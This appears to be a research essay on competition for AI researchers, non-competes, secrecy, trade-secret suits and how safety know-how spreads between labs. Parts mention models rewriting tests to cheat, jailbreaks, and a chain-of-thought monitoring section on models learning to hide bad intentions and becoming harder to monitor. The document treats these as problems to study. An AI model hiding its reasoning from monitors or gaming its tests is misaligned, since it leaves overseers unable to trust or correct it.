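The same data allow a rare test of the claim that companies hide more when their staff can easily leave. Listed American companies have to discuss valuable trade secrets in their annual reports. If companies use secrecy to make up for weak non-competes, fewer should report relying on trade secrets once the law makes it easier to keep staff.

Johnson and colleagues found that an average tightening of enforcement made a company about 1% more likely to report trade secrets, which is indistinguishable from zero and in the opposite direction to what the secrecy argument predicts. This is only slight evidence against the argument, because about 87% of the annual reports in the sample already mentioned trade secrets, and a yes-or-no measure cannot show whether a company has started keeping its researchers in separate teams or stopped publishing. Johnson and colleagues also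 cite a study of California that found companies did trade off patents against secrecy after enforcement weakened there.

### What employers would lose

The usual defence of non-competes is that they encourage employers to invest. Suppose a company could spend $2 million teaching a researcher a method that will be worth $3 million to whoever employs her. If a rival has a 50% chance of hiring her before she uses it, the company can expect only $1.5 million back, so it doesn't train her. If a non-compete cuts that chance to 20%, the company expects $2.4 million and trains her. The training is worthwhile in either case, because the method is worth $3 million at the rival too, but the first company doesn't count the rival's gain.

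PYMNTS's *A Review of the Economic Evidence on Noncompete Agreements* reports that non-competes are associated with more investment in training and capital. Johnson and colleagues found that an average tightening of non-compete rules raised listed companies' research spending relative to their assets by 10.4%. Yet those companies obtained 26.8% fewer patents, presumably because they were learning less from each other.

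Jessica Jeffers studied the same trade-off using employment histories from LinkedIn and eight changes in state law between 2008 and 2014, six of which strengthened enforcement. According to ProMarket's summary of her working paper, when enforcement became stricter, 12% fewer workers left for another job in the same industry, and the number of new companies entering knowledge-intensive sectors fell by about 18%. Established companies invested more. In an earlier draft, Jeffers (2018) estimated roughly $2 million of extra capital investment for each new company lost.

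The two studies differ on which kind of investment increases. The published version of Jeffers's paper (2024) finds more investment in physical capital, such as buildings and equipment, and Johnson and colleagues report that she found no effect on research spending. Their own study found the reverse. The results may differ because the studies used different legal changes and measured each company's exposure to the law differently. Non-competes probably encourage some kind of investment, but anyone who defends them as a way to protect research is relying on one of two conflicting results.

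The defence is even weaker for safety know-how. A company that teaches an employee a better training method loses an advantage when she takes it to a rival. If it teaches her to find dangerous flaws and she joins a rival, it loses her work but may benefit from the rival having fewer accidents, since a serious accident at one AI company could bring public anger and strict rules on all of them.

### When companies agreed not to recruit

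Some of California's largest technology companies also tried to keep their staff through secret "no-poach" agreements. From about 2005, Apple, Google, Adobe, Intel, Intuit and Pixar made these agreements, in which pairs of companies promised not to cold-call each other's employees. Court records show that in 2007 Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, that a Google recruiter had approached an Apple engineer, and Google dismissed the recruiter.

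The US Department of Justice sued the six companies in 2010, and they settled by promising to stop. A class action on behalf of about 64,000 employees followed, and in 2015 a judge approved a $415 million settlement with Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe.

The economist Matthew Gibson used salaries that employees posted on Glassdoor to compare these companies with other employers before and after the government's investigation. He estimated that the agreements lowered salaries by 5.6%, and they also reduced stock bonuses. The effect, which looks small compared with the offers of 2025, is an average across ordinary staff, and the agreements still let employees apply to rivals on their own initiative. Employees learn from cold calls what they are worth elsewhere, even if they stay. Without those calls, an employee may not know that she could safely annoy her manager.

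The case also shows that American AI companies could not limit the bidding for researchers by agreeing not to recruit each other's staff, even if they believed that less poaching would make development safer. Competition law allows such an agreement only where it is a necessary part of a legitimate joint project. Each company can still decide for itself not to match rivals' offers, as Anthropic did in 2025.

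### Two studies of AI workers

Two recent studies follow AI workers specifically. Both use employment histories collected by the data company Revelio Labs, mostly from online profiles, and identify AI workers by searching job titles and descriptions for terms such as "machine learning".

#### Whether recruits bring useful knowledge

*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) examines whether a company sells more when its recruits come from places that do a lot of AI work. It uses 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 and covers 3,502 listed American companies, of which 2,189 had hired AI workers, from a total of 15,964 employers.

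If a retailer hires three AI workers from a company where 10% of the staff work on AI and one from a company where 2% do, its "AI pool" is the weighted average, 8%. Wang and colleagues found that a 10% larger pool is associated with about 0.05% higher sales, for the same capital, materials and number of staff.

The paper describes the benefit of hiring AI workers as two to three times that of hiring ordinary IT workers, but only after adjusting for how few AI workers there are. Without that adjustment, the AI effect is smaller. In a calculation that includes both groups, a 10% larger pool of other IT workers is associated with 0.05% higher sales, compared with 0.02% for AI workers.

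Well-run companies may both attract recruits from AI-intensive employers and sell more, even if the hiring doesn't raise sales. Wang and colleagues used differences in non-compete law to address this problem. A company that usually recruits in states with weak enforcement can hire AI workers more easily, for reasons unrelated to how well it is run. Estimates based on these legal differences also show a benefit from such hiring, and the overall pattern holds when California-based companies are excluded. But the study compares companies within broad industries rather than following each one over time, so lasting differences between companies could still explain part of the result.

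Wang and colleagues also conclude that the benefit comes mainly from hiring people who worked at companies with few layers of management. Their measure is doubtful, because the companies it classes as flat may often just be big. They divide the number of employees by the number of levels in the hierarchy, and recognise at most 12 levels. A company with 100,000 employees and all 12 levels scores 8,333, and so counts as much flatter than one with 600 employees and six levels, which scores 100.

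#### Where AI workers go

The second study, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026), uses about 535 million records to map moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022.

Hiring of AI workers became more concentrated. The 10% of companies that hired the most AI workers received 55.8% of all AI moves in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. For other workers, the share stayed near 83%. Past hiring also gave companies a larger advantage in attracting AI workers than in attracting others. In Southeast Asia, a company that had hired twice as many AI workers as another attracted about 2.4 times as many new ones on average. The figure was slightly above two in the United States and Europe, and slightly below two for other workers.

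But the leading companies changed more often for AI workers than for other workers. Li and colleagues ranked companies by how many AI workers they hired from other well-connected employers. In the United States, about 73% of the companies in the top tenth were still there a year later, compared with about 91% in the equivalent ranking for other workers. A company can hire a large share of the talent one year and lose its position soon afterwards, which fits the reversals at Meta and Google DeepMind since 2025.

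Investors seem to value a strong position. Li and colleagues accounted for company size and the number of AI workers, and found that a company one standard deviation higher on this measure was worth about 2.3% more the following year. The evidence for higher profits was weaker. Recruits may have brought valuable knowledge, or a company with good prospects may attract both researchers and investors. Li and colleagues did not directly measure knowledge passing between companies, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

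#### How far this reaches the frontier

Neither study provides much evidence about the few hundred people at the centre of the bidding war. An engineer who built a shop's recommendation system counts as an AI worker, as does someone who led the training of a frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies throughout, so they could appear in the first study only as places that people left, and they do not appear in the second. Most of the data also come from before ChatGPT, when companies published far more of their methods. A recruit today may know much more that her new employer could not have read in a paper.

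### The law in 2026

California still treats almost all non-competes with employees as void. Since January 2024, its law has explicitly applied this rule regardless of where or when the employee signed. Companies there have to rely mainly on unvested shares to retain staff, but these do not prevent an employee from leaving and starting at a rival the next day.

The United States has no federal ban on non-competes, so each state's law determines whether they can be enforced. In January 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, proposed to outlaw nearly all of them. An estimated 18% of American workers had one, according to Competition Policy International (2023), and more than half of those were paid by the hour, so the proposal covered many workers besides star engineers. The commission adopted the rule in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas set it aside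 that August, and the commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025.

British courts enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's business. The government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but did not legislate. In November 2025 the next government published a paper with several options, including a limit on length, a complete ban, and a ban for people who earn less than a set amount, which would not cover well-paid AI researchers.

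#### Google DeepMind's waiting periods

The choice matters for AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the company's paid waiting periods lasted six months for some British staff and a year for some senior researchers. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind employees contacted him every week to ask how they could escape. He was not a neutral source, because Microsoft was a rival that wanted to hire such people. Google said that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively.

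A wait of this length can remove much of a recruit's value to a rival. If half of what she knows about training methods goes out of date every six months, a six-month wait halves the useful knowledge she can pass on, and a year-long wait cuts it to a quarter. Her general skill lasts longer, so the wait does more to keep a company's methods from rivals than to stop them from hiring able researchers.

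A one-year non-compete also delays the spread of safety knowledge. A researcher who has learned how to catch a model cheating on its tests cannot use that skill at another company for a year, even if her old employer would lose nothing. An employer could limit the damage by letting people move immediately to safety jobs or to government bodies that test AI models.

Waiting periods could also discourage people from speaking up. A researcher at DeepMind would keep her full salary while she waited, but a rival may not hold a job open for a year, and she would miss a year of growth in its shares. Her threat to leave is therefore less believable than if she worked in California, where a colleague could start elsewhere within days. A British limit on non-competes might change less than it seems to, because the 2023 proposal would still have let employers use long paid notice periods instead.

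### What nobody has measured

These studies agree that workers who move carry useful knowledge, and that restrictions on moving slow its spread. But they measure knowledge by patents, sales and company value, and safety know-how may not show up in any of these.

Suppose a company hires one researcher who brings a faster way to train models and another who brings a test that leads it to hold back a dangerous model for three months. The training method appears as higher sales and perhaps a patent, while the test appears as a fall in sales, if at all. Economists can follow an invention from one company to another because later patents cite earlier ones, but companies leave no such record when they copy each other's safety tests.

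Johnson and colleagues' result suggests that freer movement would lead to more inventions, which is good news in most industries. Someone who fears a race between AI companies would see it as good news only if safety know-how spreads at least as readily as knowledge of how to build stronger models. None of these studies compares how readily the two spread.

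## How safety know-how moves between laboratories and what they withhold

Papers, career histories and joint projects leave some record of how safety know-how moves between laboratories. If one laboratory has learned to detect when a model cheats on a programming task, for instance by rewriting the test meant to check its code, a rival could learn the technique in five ways.

| Channel | What would reach the rival | What would not |
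|---|---|---|
| A published paper | The idea, the main results and perhaps some code | Most failed attempts, and anything the company's reviewers cut |
| A researcher who changes employer | Her judgement about what works, including what failed | The old employer's data and tools, and whatever it learns after she leaves |
| A joint project | Results on each other's models, and conversations between the people doing the work | Whatever either company's managers or lawyers hold back |
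| An outside evaluator that tests several companies' models | A comparison of which company catches more cheating | The reasons, if the evaluator learned them in confidence |
| A formal exchange between companies | A quick warning to every member | Anything outside the agreed categories |

Hiring a researcher transfers the most detail, but only to one company. A paper conveys much less but reaches even companies that could never afford to hire its authors. For safety know-how, that reach probably matters more than detail, because an accident at the least careful company could harm everyone.

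### Methods that followed people

Training from human feedback is the best-documented case of a technique moving between laboratories. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published in 2017, describes how they used about 900 human judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Jan Leike, one of the DeepMind authors, joined OpenAI in 2021 and helped lead the work on InstructGPT. Two other authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which published a paper on its own assistant in April 2022, about a month after the InstructGPT paper.

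The method followed the researchers who developed it, but DeepMind, which Leike had left, also published a chatbot trained with human feedback that September. Anyone could read the 2017 paper. The people who moved probably brought the conviction that the method was worth trying on large language models, and the experience to do it quickly.

When Leike moved again, from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024, he said his new team would work on automating alignment research, supervising models on tasks too hard for people to check, and "weak-to-strong generalization". His OpenAI team had introduced that last idea in a December 2023 paper. To simulate humans supervising a model smarter than themselves, the team had trained GPT-4 on the answers of a much weaker model, and GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model.

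His agenda moved with him almost unchanged. Anthropic could already have read the paper and had published its own experiment on supervising strong models in 2022, but it gained someone to run the programme. OpenAI disbanded the team he had led. When a researcher takes a training recipe to a rival, her old employer normally keeps using it, but a safety programme may stop at the company she leaves.

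Laboratories can copy each other's written safety policies without hiring each other's staff. In September 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which required stronger safeguards once tests showed that its models had become dangerous in specified ways. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had helped to develop the idea and was urging all developers to adopt it. A rival could not learn from the policy's text how Anthropic's managers handled a borderline test result, but a recruit from Anthropic might be able to explain it.

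### Training recipes in China

The clearest recent accounts of know-how moving with people are about making models stronger. 智能涌现 describes two cases. Zhou Chang had worked on Alibaba's text, image and video models. ByteDance hired him in the second half of 2024 on annual pay of around ten million yuan or more, and his work there became the basis of its video model Seedance. Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, joined Moonshot AI in 2026 and is credited as an author on its K3 technical report. According to an industry source, he mainly worked on training K3 for programming tasks, which was Zhipu's speciality.

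A full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing, sometimes more than 100 million. A recruit who knows which approaches fail can therefore save her new employer more than it pays her.

Companies can also learn a good deal from candidates they never hire, because some tell interviewers how their current team works. 智能涌现 calls interviews the most frequent route for leaks of technical detail. A company that interviews ten people from the same rival could put together a fair picture of that rival's methods.

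ByteDance protects itself partly by keeping two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that one can carry on if a competitor hires the entire other team. The drawback is that more people know each method and could leak it.

These accounts come from recruiters and unnamed insiders, and they may overstate one recruit's contribution, since hundreds of people work on a large model. None of the accounts concerns safety. An interviewer who wants a better programming model has a reason to ask how a rival trains one, and the candidate shows her value by answering. She has less reason to describe a test that delayed a launch, unless the company is hiring for that kind of testing. If this is typical, researchers who change jobs pass on capability know-how more readily than safety know-how.

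### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, after relaxing some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models.

The two companies' models had different weaknesses. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Claude was at least as good at keeping a secret password but was worse at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's tests suggested that OpenAI's models could improve by flattering users less and being less willing to help with misuse.

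In their joint exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic mainly shared results and ideas for tests. OpenAI found Anthropic's tests of unusual situations useful, such as whether a model would act as a whistleblower. Neither company had to explain how it trained its models to avoid a fault. OpenAI also warned against exact comparisons, partly because each company knew its own models much better. One of OpenAI's tests reused attacks that people had devised against its own models, so it may have missed weak points in Claude.

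The tested models were already on sale, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time it published the results. Testing models before release would protect users sooner, but it would also show a rival what the developer was about to launch.

Anthropic wanted its joint safety tests with OpenAI to help the field "establish production-ready best practices", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in the month the results came out, after OpenAI's programmers allegedly broke Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. The tests went ahead anyway, which suggests that rivals can cooperate on safety during a commercial dispute.

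OpenAI thought that shared software for running the tests would make the exercise easier to repeat, and that government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute could help provide it. An evaluator that builds such tools can pass a good testing method to several companies without any of them hiring a competitor's staff.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer. A second program can read this text, known as the chain of thought, and look for signs that the model is planning something harmful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a new but fragile opportunity and urged developers to protect it. Of the paper's 41 authors, 22 worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and others came from Meta, Amazon, universities and outside evaluators.

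The paper gave competitors a shared description of a danger that each might otherwise have discovered alone: a model trained not to write certain things in its reasoning may learn to hide a bad intention instead of dropping it.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, examined what the three companies had disclosed by the middle of October 2026. For monitoring to work, they argue, five things must be true:

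1. The model needs to write out its reasoning in order to do complex tasks.
2. People can read what it writes.
3. The text matches what the model actually computed.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour.
5. Reading the text catches more than watching the model's actions would.

No company reported on all five, though at least one company reported on each. Most of the figures came from the companies' private tests, so outsiders could not reproduce them.

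Newer models became harder to monitor. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which could also do many more tasks without writing anything down. OpenAI released it anyway. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible, and Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

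The reasoning of OpenAI's models became harder to monitor even though the company had hired experts, including the 2025 paper's two lead authors. Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked at the UK AI Security Institute when the paper appeared, and Mikita Balesni worked at the evaluator Apollo Research. All three later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them in October 2026. They may have helped to get the decline disclosed, one of the steps the paper had asked companies to take, but public evidence doesn't show whether they did.

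The Hugging Face hack is a starker example of how a company can hire people who know how to prevent an accident and still not use what they know. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring written reasoning would probably have caught the models' activity, but it was not running at the time.

Davies and Bearman suggest that competition is part of the problem. Most leading developers seem to think readable reasoning is important, but each may hesitate to give up performance for it unless the others do the same. A recruit can teach her new employer how to monitor a model, but she cannot promise that its rivals will also give up performance.

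### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that AI companies set up in 2023 to work together on safety. Its director, Meserole (2026), lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all of its members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which are described in the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

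| Kind of information | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, or ways of corrupting the data a model learns from |
| Threats | Who is trying to break into a model or manipulate it, and how |
| Capabilities of concern | Signs that a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or act on its own |

About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared such information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to prepare guidance on prompts that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. It planned to try sharing with other frontier companies, since xAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

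A company can learn of a jailbreak from the Forum without hiring someone who knows about it. But the agreement is narrow. Its three categories mostly cover knowledge that a model can help with an attack, rather than knowledge of how to train it not to.

Outsiders know little about how well the exchange works. The Forum has not published how many warnings its members send or how often a member acts on one. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement is not public either, so it is unclear whether or how the Forum enforces it. The contributor also thought that managers might let researchers share sensitive safety work with other laboratories even if they would not let them publish it. That would help the members but leave out universities and smaller developers.

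In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage companies to share information. But in September, OpenAI executive Chris Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been cooperating on safety for several weeks and did not need an exemption from competition law, according to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*.

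The three companies are also planning a standards body, and are considering modeling it on the American regulator through which brokers police their own industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Such a body could make one company's safety practice a rule for all its members, which neither a recruit nor a paper can do, but it could also adopt whatever rules the three companies find convenient.

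### What companies keep back

Frontier laboratories were already publishing less by 2023, two years before the bidding war of 2025. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, design, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Earlier that year Jeff Dean had told Google's researchers to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products, according to the Washington Post.

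Google DeepMind then went further. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that the company had toughened its review process, including a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. One researcher said the company had stopped a paper that would have shown its Gemini models to be less capable or less safe than rivals. Another paper, about weaknesses in ChatGPT, was reportedly held back because it might look like an attack on OpenAI. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws and said it tells other developers about such flaws before publishing.

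Delaying a paper by six months leaves users exposed if it describes a flaw in models already on sale, but little is lost if it describes a way to measure a risk that will become serious in three years. A rule that delays whatever is commercially "strategic" doesn't account for this difference.

Companies also restrict what their own staff can see. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its first reasoning model, employees could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues admitted to the project. The company called such limits "tents". It also kept some technology on computers not connected to other networks. These measures make theft harder, but safety researchers outside a project cannot question decisions they have not heard about.

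### Trade-secret suits

A company can also sue when employees leave with its secrets. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies are turning to these suits because competition for engineers is fierce and other legal protection for AI technology is weak.

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that it had poached staff to obtain confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports.

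xAI's second attempt focused on Xuechen Li, an engineer who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI wanted to learn how it had trained its Grok 4 model. On 15 June Lin dismissed this version too. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that she considered it routine to ask candidates about their past work, and feared that employers could otherwise become liable whenever they did so. OpenAI says that Li never worked for it and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. Li, whom xAI is suing separately, denies wrongdoing.

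Lin did not let xAI amend its complaint again, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI gave notice in July that it would appeal, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

If the ruling stands, a company in California will find it hard to sue a rival over what candidates say in interviews unless it can show the rival pressed them for secrets. A legal analysis on Mondaq groups the decision with other cases in which courts refused to assume that a company had used a secret just because it hired people who knew it.

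A company that gets past this stage must still prove that its rival used the secret. That would be one of the hardest questions in any such case, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an article by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. Unlike a copied circuit board, which looks like the original, a finished model shows little of how its developers trained it.

In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, alleging that they had taken secrets to help OpenAI build consumer devices. The defendants deny this, and the case is still in court. OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November, alleging that Apple rehired a man who took OpenAI's hardware plans when he left after six months there, and that Apple tried to frighten other employees out of leaving. Apple denies using the rehired employee to get confidential information. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI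 countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026), OpenAI says that 400 people have left Apple to join it. Because the case is about devices, it reveals little about how companies guard their models.

Both suits could make researchers more cautious about sharing safety methods, although neither is about those methods. Someone who has spent years looking for flaws in one company's models cannot easily tell which of her techniques a court would consider secret. Companies could remove that worry by listing the kinds of safety work former employees may use elsewhere.

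### Poaching and the other causes of secrecy

The bidding war cannot have started the move towards secrecy, because GPT-4's report and Google's first restrictions came two years before Meta's offers. But the bidding war may have increased secrecy. Looking at what companies hide is one way to judge whether it did, because companies with different fears should hide different things.

| What a company fears | What it would hide first |
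|---|---|
| Competing products | Methods that improve its own products, and results that embarrass them |
| Poaching | The names of its best people, and parts of each method from staff who could leave |
| Spying and copying | The files that make up a trained model, and the model's raw reasoning |
| Misuse | Models or details that would help someone do harm |

Product competition explains DeepMind's reported publication rules much better than poaching does. Keeping a paper about Gemini's faults from the public does not stop a former employee from passing on a training method.

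The tents at OpenAI could be a response to poaching or to spying. The Financial Times linked the company's tighter security mainly to foreign espionage, and reported that OpenAI sped it up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*.

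Distillation also gives companies a reason to hide their models' written reasoning, which safety researchers want to read. Davies and Bearman accept that a rival could train its own model on this text, and that the text sometimes contains dangerous information. They therefore recommend that companies show it only to qualified outsiders. Keeping staff from leaving would not prevent distillation, because a customer using a false name can copy a model's answers without an employee's help.

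Researchers themselves also put competition first. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, when Meta's offers were still fresh. They asked whether companies would release models that could do AI research. The most common reasons for expecting companies to keep them internal were:

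| Reason | Interviews in which it came up |
|---|---|
| Releasing the model would help competitors | 12 |
| The company would rather use its limited computing for its own research | 10 |
| Others might misuse or copy the model | 6 |

The loss of staff was not among them. This is only modest evidence, because the question was about releasing models rather than publishing methods, and only 25 of the 182 researchers Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part. Some participants thought insiders would leak news of important advances whatever their companies wanted.

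If companies fear poaching, the clearest sign should be whether they name their researchers. Chinese recruiters look for candidates in the author lists of papers and software projects, and some use AI to read the papers and write flattering emails to the authors, according to 智能涌现. A company that mainly feared poaching would stop publishing those lists, but Moonshot named Cheng in its K3 report soon after hiring him from Zhipu. Researchers want public credit, so a company that withholds it may find it harder to recruit.

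On this evidence, poaching probably causes less secrecy than product competition or copying does. It may matter more inside companies, where managers decide how many colleagues can know about a project, but outsiders see very little of those decisions.

### Whether mobility makes companies disclose less

Older industries offer a more direct test. In *Labor Mobility of Scientists, Technological Diffusion, and the Firm's Patenting Decision*, Kim and Marschke (2005) asked what a company does when its scientists may leave to join or start a rival. The company can keep an invention secret, but secrecy fails if a scientist leaves and reveals the invention. A patent makes the invention public but gives the company the right to stop others from using it.

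In a made-up example, an invention is worth $10 million if it stays secret, $3 million if it leaks, and $8 million with a patent. If the scientist has a 10% chance of leaving and taking it to a rival, secrecy is worth $9.3 million on average, so the company keeps it secret. If the chance is 40%, secrecy is worth only $7.2 million, so the company does better to patent. Patenting becomes the better choice when the chance of leaving is above about 29%.

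Kim and Marschke found evidence for this among American companies. Those at higher risk of losing scientists obtained more patents relative to their research spending. Mobility therefore seems to have made those companies reveal more, the opposite of what the secrecy argument predicts. Their model also predicts that companies spend less on research when scientists are likely to leave, but their evidence supports only the prediction about patents.

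The finding may not extend to training recipes, because it is hard to prove that a rival is using one. This problem makes trade-secret suits difficult, and it also makes a patent less valuable. If the patent in the example were worth only $4 million, the company would keep the invention secret unless the chance of a leak exceeded 86%.

Patents can also restrict what former employees pass on. Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis (2009) studied the American semiconductor industry in *Reputations for Toughness in Patent Enforcement*. When inventors left companies that often sued over patents, their new employers built less on the old companies' work than they otherwise would have. AI companies that sue often might similarly limit the spread of safety know-how, even if they lose in court, because their former employees would be careful about what they say.

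These results weaken the secrecy argument as a general rule. Companies that lose scientists do not always publish less, and tighter non-compete laws did not lead companies to report fewer trade secrets. But neither finding applies to a company whose most valuable knowledge is hard to patent and easy to explain in an interview.

### The experts who could check

When companies publish less, the public depends more on outsiders who can judge the companies' claims, but many of those outsiders have joined the companies. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70% of people with new AI doctorates in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

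The movement was therefore well under way before companies offered the largest pay packages, and it has continued since. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), the economist Bharat Chandar and the lawyer Kevin Frazier describe friends and colleagues leaving Stanford, the University of Texas and other institutions for AI companies, and worry that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

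Researchers who stay at universities also fall behind. Chandar and Frazier note that OpenAI's staff use models months ahead of those the public can buy. By OpenAI's measure, the median researcher there gets the equivalent of 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day of human labour. A professor who tests a company's claims on the public version may be studying a model the company has already replaced.

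A university that matched an AI company's salaries would still need computing power and permission to examine unreleased models. Davies and Bearman could compare what three companies had disclosed about monitoring, but they could not rerun the companies' tests. They recommend that evaluators who work inside the companies or an independent verification organisation repeat their audit with deeper access.

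Such bodies would have to recruit from the same small group of people. Korbak, Balesni and Wang all worked for outside evaluators before they joined OpenAI. Each such hire gives the company someone who knows how to find its faults, but leaves one fewer outsider who could report them publicly without its permission.

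## What competition for bankers did to risk control

Banks, like AI companies, employ people to find dangers that their most profitable colleagues might prefer to ignore. In banking, these people are called risk controllers. They limit how much traders can stake, check how traders value their holdings, and can block deals. Banks have bid against each other for traders for decades, and since the financial crisis of 2008, economists and regulators have studied the effects far more closely than anyone has studied the effects of bidding among AI companies.

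### How banks paid traders before 2008

Banks lured traders from rivals with guaranteed bonuses, which promised a minimum payment whatever the trader's results, and with buy-out awards. They also hired whole teams. Deutsche Bank built much of its investment bank by hiring Edson Mitchell from Merrill Lynch in 1995, and he brought many colleagues with him. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the world's financial regulators, said that guaranteed bonuses were incompatible with sound risk management and should be given only to new recruits in their first year.

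Most bonuses depended on the profit a trader had made that year, and banks usually paid much of the money soon after the year ended. Suppose a trader sells insurance against a rare event. The business brings in £10 million a year, but each year there is a 10% chance that the bank has to pay out £150 million, so on average it loses £5 million a year. The trader's bonus is a tenth of each year's profit. There is a 59% chance that nothing goes wrong for five years. She would then have collected £5 million in bonuses and have a perfect record to show other banks, and if one of them hired her, her old bank would still be liable for the insurance she had sold.

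A risk controller who blocks this trade gives up £10 million of visible income to avoid a loss that probably won't happen this year. If the trader can threaten to take her business to a bank with looser limits, managers have another reason to overrule the controller.

The Swiss bank UBS lost about $18.7 billion on American mortgages in 2007. In a report the next year, it told shareholders that it had similarly based traders' bonuses on revenue, with no formal allowance for whether the earnings would last.

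Risk controllers seem to have made a difference where they had enough standing. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored American banks on the strength of their risk control, including whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives and how her pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. A cautious board might both pay its risk officer well and avoid bad loans, so the pay itself may not have protected the banks, but it is at least a sign of whether managers listen to her.

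### Bonuses and risk in three countries

*Incentive pay and bank risk-taking* (Efing, Hau and colleagues, 2015) compared bonuses with trading results at 67 Austrian, German and Swiss banks. The payroll data were unusually detailed, covering 1.2 million employee-years in a 2014 draft. Banks that paid traders and investment bankers a larger share of their income as bonuses had higher but more volatile trading income. The link was strongest between 2003 and 2007, when bonuses were also highest.

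A bank that has already decided to gamble might choose both large bonuses and risky trades, in which case the bonuses are not the cause. To address this, Efing and colleagues used the size of bonuses in unrelated divisions, such as retail banking, to predict how a bank would pay its traders. They still found a link between bonuses and risky trading, which makes the result more convincing, although a bank with aggressive managers might pay big bonuses in every division and also trade recklessly.

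By the paper's calculations, the extra income did not make up for the extra risk, and bonuses before the crisis were too strong even from the banks' own point of view. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a bank that cut its bonuses alone would lose its best traders, which is one possible reason banks still paid them. But the paper's data cover pay, not recruitment, so they cannot show that poaching pushed bonuses up.

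### Advisers who lose one job and find another

Competition can also undo a punishment for misconduct. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) studied US financial advisers, who help households invest. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. About a third of those with a record had offended more than once.

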